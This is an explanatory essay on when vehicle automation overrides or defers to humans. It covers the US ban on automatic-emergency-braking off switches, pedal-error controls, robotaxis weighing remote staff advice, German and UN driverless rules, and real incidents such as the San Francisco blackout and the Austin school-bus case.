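A driver who overrides automatic braking with a pedal cancels one application of the brakes, while an off switch removes the protection for the rest of the trip, including from hazards the driver never notices. American regulators have decided not to allow an off switch.

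*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets out a standard called FMVSS 127. The standard will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks, and it forbids manufacturers to fit a control whose only function is to turn AEB off. Other controls may turn it off as a side effect. For example, selecting a towing mode may turn off AEB because hard braking with an unbraked trailer can make the vehicle jack-knife. A warning light must stay on while AEB is off, and AEB must come back on the next time the driver starts the car, except in some off-road configurations.

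Carmakers and their suppliers objected during the consultation. ASC, an industry group, argued that where the driver has the main responsibility, automatic emergency braking (AEB) is an "assist function" that the driver should be able to turn off. That view is close to the thinking behind UN Regulation No. 171. NHTSA disagreed with the description and said it wouldn't justify an off switch even if it were accurate. It also pointed out that nobody had explained why safety required one.

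In November 2024, NHTSA published its response to petitions against the standard, under the same title. The petitioners had listed racetracks, parades, car shows and vehicles that follow cycling races, where people and cars deliberately come unusually close. A canoe on the roof might also hang in front of a sensor. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect such equipment and turn itself off, and that a car built for public roads must meet the standard even if its owner also races it. This reply addresses the canoe problem better than the parade problem, because a car has no obvious way to tell a marching band from a crowd that has wandered into the road, while its driver can do so at a glance.

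Volkswagen offered data from Europe, where the UN's Regulation No. 152 allows a switch for automatic emergency braking (AEB) if turning it off takes at least two deliberate actions and it comes back on at each start. Across more than 30,000 cars and 12 million trips, drivers turned AEB off on fewer than 0.005% of trips, or roughly 600. They turned it off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars, about 60. The petitioners concluded that a switch would hardly reduce the benefits of AEB. NHTSA replied that the data were not persuasive because European roads and driving habits differ too much from American ones.

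Volkswagen's figures can support either allowing the switch or forbidding it. If so few drivers use it, allowing it reduces safety only slightly, but forbidding it inconveniences hardly anyone. The figures also don't show why drivers turned the system off on those 600 trips, so we can't tell whether they were right to do so. I expect the answer to differ between a parade and a motorway.

NHTSA allowed an off switch only for police, who sometimes need to do what the system is designed to prevent. Officers may hit a fleeing car on purpose to disable it, and they drive in tight formation when escorting someone.

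Several manufacturers also warned that AEB would have to brake while the driver could still steer round the obstacle, because the standard requires cars to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 100 km/h. Rough arithmetic supports them. Moving 2 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, in which a car doing 100 km/h covers 25 m. To stop at 0.9 g, the same car has to start braking 44 m away. Between 44 m and 25 m from a stationary car, then, the driver can still steer round it, but AEB must already be braking to avoid contact. At 30 km/h, the car needs over 7 m to swerve but only 4 m to stop, so AEB can wait until it is too late to steer clear.

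FMVSS 127 does not bind carmakers yet. Most must comply by 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency cited preliminary tests in which automatic emergency braking on 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

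Despite its headline, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a proposed rule, so the 2029 date stands for now. The other changes it lists concern test speeds and malfunction detection, and none would bring back the off switch. Carmakers sued to challenge the standard in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court put the case on hold the following month. The case was still pending when NHTSA made its proposal, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

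### The wrong pedal

Pedal-error control is for drivers who press the accelerator by mistake, so letting the accelerator override it would leave them unprotected. According to EVKX, it detects abnormal acceleration from low speed, whereas AEB is mainly for collisions during road driving. The two systems may share sensors and brakes, but flooring the accelerator can override AEB and trigger pedal-error control.

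The control can't detect what the driver intends, so it relies on the fact that drivers rarely floor the accelerator on purpose with a wall just ahead. Suppose that in 10 million parking manoeuvres, drivers mix up the pedals 100 times and floor the accelerator in 80 of those cases, while another 10 drivers floor it deliberately. Then 80 of the 90 hard presses, or 89%, are mistakes. A gentle press would be very little evidence of a mistake, because drivers routinely creep towards walls when they park.

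These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the place. Where people have to climb a steep kerb to park, there might be 200 deliberate presses instead of 10. The driver would then be right in 200 of 280 cases, or 71% of the time. That is still below the 95% threshold from the earlier example, so a refusal that delays the driver by a few seconds would remain worthwhile, but most of the drivers it annoyed would have meant to press.

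A car can partly refuse its driver by reducing the engine's or motor's pull instead of cutting it off. If a car standing 1.5 m from a wall accelerates at 4 m/s², it hits the wall after 0.9 seconds at 12 km/h, probably before the driver has understood what is wrong. If the system holds the acceleration to 0.5 m/s², the car takes 2.4 seconds to reach the wall and hits it at 4 km/h. That gives the driver time to lift their foot off the accelerator, and a driver who meant to move forward still can. Systems that also brake, or hold the car after it stops, can prevent the contact altogether, but they take more control away from a driver who was right to accelerate.

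If the system lets drivers override it with a second, deliberate action, that action can't be pressing the accelerator harder, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will do that anyway when the car doesn't stop. Lifting the foot and pressing again at least gives the driver a chance to notice the mistake.

The United Nations treaty record lists 59 parties to UN Regulation No. 175. Work on extending the regulation began before it took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists an April 2025 proposal for a new series of amendments, and EVKX reports that amendments adopted that year extended the regulation to more kinds of sudden acceleration. By May 2026, a working group was meeting about a separate global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*.

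### How common are pedal errors, and does the control prevent crashes?

The available figures show who confuses the pedals more clearly than how often it happens. UN News reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely to press the wrong pedal than other generations. If that holds for the invented car park above, 640 of 650 hard presses by older drivers would be mistakes, or 98%, which makes a very strong case for refusing those presses. But if the figure comes from crash records, it may partly reflect how quickly people correct themselves, because those records would leave out a younger driver who hits the wrong pedal and lifts off in time.

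The British finding that automatic cars account for seven in eight pedal mix-ups has a similar gap, because it leaves out how much of the driving automatics do. Their rate of mix-ups would be 7 times that of manual cars if they did half of the driving, and 21 times if they did a quarter.

Track tests can show whether a control works in a particular situation. BSI's *Road vehicles test method to evaluate the performance of acceleration control* measures how well a light vehicle starting from standstill, forwards or in reverse, avoids or softens a collision with another car. It covers only acceleration in a straight line. A driver hitting the wrong pedal while turning into a parking space is harder for the sensors to deal with, and a good test result doesn't show that the car would handle that situation.

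Proving a benefit on real roads takes a lot of data. If pedal errors cause 1% of crashes and the control prevents half of those, total crashes would fall by 0.5%. For a fall that small to be twice the size of the random error, a study would need about 320,000 crashes among cars with the control and as many among comparable cars without it. A study that counted only pedal-error crashes would need far fewer, but someone would have to classify each crash correctly, and a driver who pressed the wrong pedal may sincerely insist that it was the brake. The comparison can also mislead if the control is an optional extra, since cautious people may be more likely to buy it.

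## Whose instructions does a driverless car follow?

A driverless taxi may get instructions from the company's remote staff, its passengers or a police officer standing in the road. The companies have given their remote staff little power over the car. Most of the seven operators that Senator Markey questioned in February 2026 described vehicles that treat instructions from staff as suggestions. Aurora's driverless lorries, for example, act on a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so (Aurora, 2026). Nuro wrote that its system overrides remote staff when their input could create a risk.

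### The car asks and a person answers

A Waymo car contacts the company's staff when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. Staff don't watch the car and wait for it to make a mistake. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close. A member of staff views live pictures from its cameras and a 3D model of what it has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers.

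Staff can tell the car that a lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. The car keeps control while it waits for an answer, then compares the answer with what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make space and then accepted a suggestion to rejoin traffic.

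According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies, sometimes because the scene has changed. Some questions aren't about driving, such as whether the car is clean.

Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan along with the question. A staff member approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. If the car then detects an object in its path, it won't go, whatever the person suggested. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and the company's system blocks expired commands. The expiry check is useful because an answer such as "the left lane is clear" may be true when someone sends it but false three seconds later.

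A car can easily refuse bad advice when its own sensors detect the danger. It is in a much weaker position when the advice answers a question that it couldn't answer itself. Suppose the car is 70% sure that a lane is open, a member of staff says it is closed, and staff are right 95% of the time. If the car's errors and the person's are independent, the chance that the lane is closed is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 89%,

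so the car should take the person's word for it. Now suppose the person says the path is clear, but the car is 99.9% sure that someone is standing in it. The same calculation gives the person only a 2% chance of being right, and the car should stay where it is. A car that weighs advice sensibly will therefore ignore someone who overlooks a pedestrian, but it will usually believe someone who misreads a sign.

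*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. The incident made the senator's staff doubt the companies' assurances. A bus's stop sign is a legal barrier, and the road beside it may have looked clear to the car's sensors, which may explain why the car accepted the advice. The incident shows that a car able to reject bad advice won't always do so, though a single case can't show how often cars accept it.

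Companies have reasons besides road safety to let their vehicles refuse remote advice. Aurora's remote link carries no commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so neither staff nor an intruder could use it to drive a lorry. An intruder could still send bad advice, and then the lorry's ability to refuse would be the main defence. The veto also helps the staff count as remote assistants rather than remote drivers under SAE International's definitions. If a car had to follow any path a staff member drew for it, that person would look much more like a driver. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe the veto in strong terms.

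### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Having 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 staff hours a week. That is about 106 seconds per ride, including time spent waiting for questions, so the staff can't be supervising most of the driving.

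The ratio doesn't show that the cars rarely need help, though. If staff were busy half of the time and each question took 20 seconds, there would be between two and three questions per ride. All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the number of requests is not very informative, since the car withdraws or resolves so many of them. Waymo could answer that objection by publishing how often advice changed what a car did. Motional did say that about 90% of its requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, and that about 6% do now. Without the total number of requests, that drop might mean that the cars have become much better at getting round obstacles or that they now ask more often about other things.

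A small team also relies on cars sending requests at different times. If all 3,000 Waymo cars sent requests at once and each took 20 seconds to answer, the last car would wait about 14 minutes. A power cut in San Francisco exposed this weakness on a smaller scale.

Critics have paid more attention to the delay on the connection. The table shows how far a car travels while a message goes one way, using the delays the companies gave Senator Markey's office. Waymo's figures are medians, and the others are averages unless marked otherwise.

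| Connection | One-way delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 1.4–1.9 m | 2.8–3.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| Motional, car to staff | 300 ms | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.6 m | 9.3 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |

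Senator Markey's office argues that the spread shows that each company sets its own safety threshold. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

When a car asks a remote worker for help, the worker's thinking time adds far more delay than the connection does. Waymo says its staff answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. If a worker thinks for three seconds, a car still moving at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. Roughly half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines, and the slower connection there adds only about 3 metres compared with the American one, counting both directions. The extra delay is a poor argument against overseas staff, particularly as a car that needs help has often stopped already.

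The senator's office has a better argument about driving licences. Waymo's overseas staff need a Philippine licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules, but a car is most likely to rely on a person for questions about signs and road markings, so the person's knowledge of those rules matters more than a tenth of a second's delay in the connection. The senator's office asked whether the person who advised the car at the school bus had an American licence, but its report doesn't include an answer.

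### When staff can move a car

When a car has stopped in a bad place and can't work out how to leave, advice doesn't help, so Waymo has built a tool that gives staff something closer to control. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of Waymo's American response team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph (about 3 km/h), with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

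Waymo says it has no remote drivers. That is a fair description of its ordinary work, but it fits less well when a person uses the tool to decide that the car should move and roughly where. The low speed and short distance limit the harm a mistake could do.

Tesla's letter describes a wider set of powers. Its remote staff can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination, lock or unlock its doors, and reboot its systems. As a last resort they can drive it, but they may take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Before accepting any command, the car checks the quality of the connection and the health of its own systems.

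The speed limit makes sense given the delay. Tesla didn't disclose its figure, but with a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, as at Waymo's American centres, a car at 16 km/h would travel about 1.3 metres between its camera recording something and the response arriving, even if the operator reacted instantly. At 100 km/h it would travel more than 8 metres. The delay matters less when a person only advises the car, because the car stays in control of its own driving while the advice is on its way.

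Tesla staff get direct control of a car only if the automated driving system grants it, which is odd because they are supposed to help when that system can't work out what to do. Carey's argument about off switches applies here, since a fault in the main software could also stop staff from taking control. This is a small worry if the checks that grant access are simple and separate from the rest of the software, but the letter doesn't describe how they work. When remote rescue fails, someone has to go to the car and move it by hand.

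Some operators rely more heavily on remote driving. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Baidu and WeRide, employ people who can drive their vehicles remotely. It gives no speed limits or delays for these systems, so it is hard to tell how similar they are to Tesla's last-resort remote driving.

### Germany requires the car to refuse

American operators chose to let their cars reject advice, but in Germany the Road Traffic Act requires that cars be able to do so. Since 2021 the Act has provided for a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres for a driverless vehicle and deactivate it. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car can get past only by crossing a solid white line, the car stops and proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it.

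Under § 1e(2) No. 5, the vehicle must be able to check any manoeuvre the supervisor sets. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not perform it and must bring itself to a minimal risk condition instead.

This is narrower than the discretion Waymo claims for its cars, which may reject a suggestion whenever the system "deems it appropriate". No. 5 gives a German car no ground for refusing to cross the line merely because its software rates waiting as the better option. The person judges whether an exception to the traffic rules is justified, and the car checks whether anyone is in the way. This division is sensible because each does the part it can do better.

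However, the check has the same weakness as the American one, because a car can protect only the people it detects or expects. No. 5 would stop a car from passing a school bus on a supervisor's instructions only if the car's software allows for a child who might step out from behind the bus.

The Act treats a request to stop differently. Under § 1e(2) No. 8, the supervisor or the vehicle's occupants must be able to deactivate the system at any time, and the car may not check whether they have a good reason. The car must then reach the minimal risk condition by itself, so it decides how to stop. If a passenger deactivates the system on a level crossing, the car should therefore clear the rails before stopping, provided that it recognises where it is and can still move.

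Both provisions fit the earlier decision rule, and No. 8 specifies in advance how the car responds to a stop request rather than leaving that decision to the car.

The original bill gave only the technical supervisor the power to deactivate. The parliamentary committee that examined it added the occupants. The addition makes practical sense because a supervisor needs a working connection and has to learn of the problem first, while a passenger can notice it directly, for example by smelling smoke.

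### What a passenger can do

For most passengers, stopping the car is the only override available. A stop button works differently from a brake pedal because the automated driving system chooses where to stop. If the nearest safe place is 200 metres ahead, a car averaging 30 km/h takes 24 seconds to get there, and a frightened passenger may well think the button is broken. A message confirming that the car has received the request would help passengers tell a delay from a refusal.

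In a car with a steering wheel, a passenger who asks to take over may have to wait, as in SAE International's example of the tight bend. That delay is compatible with the German right to deactivate "at any time" because deactivation doesn't give the passenger control of the steering. The car starts to stop straight away, which doesn't rely on the passenger being able to drive safely.

Tesla's riders can also ask for help and speak to remote staff over a two-way audio link, and Waymo's response team deals with riders too. Motional's remote staff have no access to the cabin's cameras, sensors or microphones. This protects passengers' privacy, but it also means they can't hear a passenger warn that the car is about to make a mistake. Even with an audio link, a conversation takes several seconds, so it can't replace a stop control in the car.

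None of this helps a passenger who needs the car to keep moving. Suppose two men stand in front of a taxi at night to frighten the person inside. The passenger wants it to edge forward, as many human drivers would. The car stays still because the rule that protects people around it applies whatever their reason for being there. In Germany, the technical supervisor couldn't order it forward either if the manoeuvre would endanger the men. The car may be able to back away, but if another car is behind it, the passenger can only wait and call the police.

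### The United Nations regulation leaves gaps

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved a regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185. It covers passenger cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle regulations. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month. But under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, governments have six months to object, so the earliest date is about 30 January 2027. The regulation will take effect on adoption unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

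Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a braking threshold at which the car may suppress a driver's input. The new regulation relies less on fixed tests of that kind. Manufacturers must instead make a documented case that their system is safe, run an audited safety management system, and report on how the vehicles perform in use. This approach suits a technology that must handle many different streets, but it may make refusals less predictable, since two manufacturers could justify different rules for the same instruction.

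The regulation distinguishes systems that need a fallback user, who takes over when prompted, from systems that don't. A driverless taxi is the second kind. According to drafting papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a car with a fallback user must continuously show that person enough information to take over, for example through dashboard symbols or coloured lighting.

The car also checks where the user is looking. In spring 2026 the drafting group accepted a proposal that lists the relevant areas as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Looking at one of them may be enough, depending on the system and the traffic. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account of the regulation's global counterpart by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, describes the user's readiness as something the system must verify before transferring control. If that also applies when the user asks for control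 unprompted, someone reading a phone would have to look up before taking over, a mild refusal similar to an off switch that works only while the driver is holding the wheel.

The drafting group says that the provision on deactivation needs amendment or improvement, and that the first version doesn't address remote assistance. Common rules for a passenger's stop request would fit under deactivation. For now, the German Act is clearer on both deactivation and remote assistance.

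Official guidance will fill some of the gaps, although it can't add new obligations. Under one proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "remote intervention" covers cases where the system needs support but still performs the entire driving task. Waymo's question-and-answer arrangement fits that description, but Tesla's last resort doesn't, because a person is steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises another proposal, from SAE International, as requiring a car that leaves the conditions it was built for to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, with or without a fallback user.

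The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That would be about two months after the regulation itself might take effect.

### Orders from police officers and firefighters

Police officers and firefighters have no account with the taxi company, and they may need a car to do something its passengers and staff would never ask for. National law determines which orders they may give, and the United Nations regulation requires the car's driving system to have ways of detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents".

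A British proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, gives examples of what an agent may tell the car to do: pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a road, or not overtake. The agent may use lights, sirens, a spoken message or a written sign. Nearly all these instructions tell the car to stop or hold back, which automated systems do readily. The exception is "move out of the way", which is probably the instruction a fire crew needs most.

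The car first has to recognise the instruction. Waymo says its cars can follow a crossing guard's directions without help from staff, but an officer's improvised gestures in the rain may be harder. The car also has to decide whether the person has any authority. Sirens and hand signals don't prove identity, and anyone can buy a reflective jacket.

The level of certainty required before the car obeys an order depends on the order. With the invented losses used earlier, it should obey a signal to stop even if there is only a 5% chance that the signal is justified. If someone waves it through a red light, and obeying wrongly could cause a crash while refusing wrongly would cause a delay of a few seconds, it should obey only if the chance that the signal is justified is about 95%. But if an officer is waving it through to clear a path for an ambulance, refusing could lead to a death. If we set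 that loss at half the loss from a crash, the threshold falls to 100/150, or 67%. Remote staff can help because they may recognise a fire crew at once from the camera pictures.

The drafters disagree about how much of the response can come from a person instead of the automated system. The British proposal would let manufacturers use remote intervention or allow the officer to drive the car. A competing proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would make the system responsible for both detecting and responding to instructions, and would drop the examples of remote intervention until the next phase of the work. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would allow handing control to the fallback user, or deactivating the system so that someone else can comply.

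Deactivation works well if an officer can then get in and drive. If the car is an empty taxi without a steering wheel, deactivation could leave it blocking a hydrant that a fire crew has to use. A manufacturer that relies on deactivation therefore needs to give the crew a way to move the car afterwards.

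## What happened on the road when people tried to intervene?

On 20 December 2025, the power failed across nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for their answer.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

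The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which California counts as "stoppage events". The total includes stops in ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

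Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, over three quarters of the crossings involved no long stop. The trouble came from many cars sending requests to staff at once. If 70 staff had been on duty, as in February 2026, and each answer took 20 seconds, they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about four minutes. The delays lasted much longer, so probably either the cars sent new requests at one junction after another or the answers took more than 20 seconds.

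These cars deferred to people rather than refusing them, but the people responded too slowly. The cars would have caused less congestion if they had made more decisions on their own. Waymo has since moved slightly in that direction. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions they send.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that a disabled Waymo car delayed by 40 minutes. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

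San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals when a robotaxi is in their way. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves that day, but the city documented at least four such incidents and thinks it missed many more.

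A crew stuck behind a robotaxi has almost no working control over it when the company doesn't answer the phone. The car has a steering wheel, but the crew may need the company's help to use it.

### A wrong answer at a school bus

About three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car requested help and received a wrong answer. The account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it.

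The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The car accepted the worker's answer, when rejecting it would have been better. The worker was in the United States, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake.

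Designing a car that would have ignored the worker is hard, because there is little point in asking a question and disregarding the reply. But the car could require more certainty to pass a bus than to wait behind one. Suppose it had estimated an 80% chance that the signals were active, and staff are right 95% of the time. The calculation used earlier for a closed lane then gives the "No" an 83% chance of being correct.

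A car that acts on whichever answer is more likely would go. But under the earlier decision rule, with its invented losses of 100 for wrongly passing the bus and 5 for waiting needlessly, the car should go only if the worker is at least 95% likely to be right. The chance is lower than that, so the car should stay and ask someone else. A second, independent "No" would raise the chance to about 99%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the second person would look at the same pictures and might make the same mistake.

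Remote staff may not have caused most of the other school-bus violations. Austin's school district had counted 19 by November 2025, according to The Austin Chronicle. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December to update their software, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after it.

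### Police officers and hand signals

Early on 1 March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in central Austin. The ambulance took another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within 90 seconds of arriving, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Waymo, quoted in Witherite Law's *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self-driving cars in emergencies*, said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and a nearby officer assisted. City officials said the blockage didn't affect patient care.

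A few streets away, four or five more Waymo cars had stopped at a junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police officers and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, but the cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told councillors that driverless cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers". If the software recognised the officers' gestures but gave priority to the lights, that would be refusal by design. But The Austin Chronicle also quotes a fire chief who said the lights went through several cycles while his crew were waving, and a car following the lights should have left on the first green. It seems more likely that the cars didn't recognise the gestures, or that something else at the scene kept them still. Waymo gave the city a confidential account of the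 night, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

A car that understands a signal may still stop following it too soon. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car set off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

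The car accepted the order but then failed to retain it, so this wasn't a refusal. Most drivers know that an officer's signal to stop normally lasts until the officer gives another one. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall about two weeks later. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars.

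On the day Waymo completed that update, another of its cars tried to get past the California Highway Patrol on a freeway near San Francisco. Officers were holding traffic behind their patrol cars while they cleared debris, and the Waymo car edged towards a gap between the patrol cars. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the officers drove into the gap, and that the car eventually stopped trying to pass and waited with everyone else.

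Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police who hold back traffic like this are improvising temporary rules, which a human driver can usually infer from seeing a patrol car weave across the lanes with its lights on. The Waymo car apparently couldn't, so its software seems to have failed to recognize the rules rather than refused to follow them.

In July 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to the companies about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Stumpf's *'Public Trust Is Earned'*. In the letter, he described a car's inability to detect and respond to an emergency scene as "a functional insufficiency", according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Morrison rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

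The methods that worked best in these incidents didn't require the car to interpret anything. On Nueces Street an officer drove the car away, and on the freeway the officers blocked the car's path. Driving the car away requires a steering wheel, which some newer robotaxis don't have. Blocking works because the car won't drive into an obstacle, so anyone can do it.

### Passengers who wanted to leave

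In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. She asked them to move, but they stayed, according to KQED. She had no control that would make the car drive forward, so it didn't refuse an instruction from her.

In a video reported in January 2025, a Waymo car repeatedly circled a car park while its passenger, Mike Johns, worried about missing a flight. A support agent talking to him over the car's speakers suggested a "routing issue" but could do little to stop the circling, according to Fortune's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control* (2025). Johns told the agent that he couldn't get out.

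Johns could have pressed a "Pull over" button, in Waymo's app or on the passenger screen, that tells the car to find a safe place to stop. His spokesperson told Ars Technica (*I'm getting dizzy*) that Johns "was not immediately aware" of it. The Autopian notes that the remote operator does stop the car at the end of the video, and doubts that Johns was ever really trapped.

The circling was probably a breakdown, although Johns's spokesperson said Johns never received an explanation. There is no sign that he pressed the button, so nobody can say whether the car would have responded. The support agent could have mentioned the button, which is of little use to a frightened passenger who doesn't know about it.

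A much larger breakdown happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the night of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in five minutes. AP reports that when nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone.

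The robotaxis' doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Others were on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops.

Police said that these cars were unable to move, so a passenger's instruction would have made no difference, though to the passengers the cars may have seemed to be refusing to go on. The stops were deliberate in the sense that designers want a faulty car to stop. Baidu employs people who can drive its cars remotely, but they can't do much with a car that can't move.

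The number of cars made the stops more dangerous. When a hundred cars stop in their lanes on the same evening, some will be on fast roads, and there won't be enough staff nearby to reach them all quickly.

### When there was a driver at the wheel

Drivers sometimes report that a car accelerated by itself or wouldn't let them brake. Investigators have often found that the driver was pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. If a car did ignore the brake, that would be either a serious breakdown or a very badly designed refusal.

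In January 2021, NHTSA turned down a petition to investigate sudden acceleration in Tesla cars. In every crash for which the agency could examine the car's data, the evidence pointed to the driver pressing the wrong pedal. As with other pedal errors, the drivers may have believed they were braking.

The finding applies only to the crashes NHTSA examined. It doesn't rule out that another car could refuse a driver's override, particularly as UN Regulation No. 157 now allows some cars to suppress a driver's input. If a driver complains that the steering wheel didn't respond, the investigator will have to check whether the software was responsible.

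Test drivers sit behind the wheel of a self-driving car and take over when they think it is about to make a mistake. The car lets them, so these takeovers aren't examples of refusal, but a simulation can estimate what would have happened if the car had kept driving itself.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which Waymo published in 2020, covers 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. Waymo's researchers simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over when they did. They found 29 cases in which the car would have touched another vehicle, person or object, in addition to 18 contacts that actually happened. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

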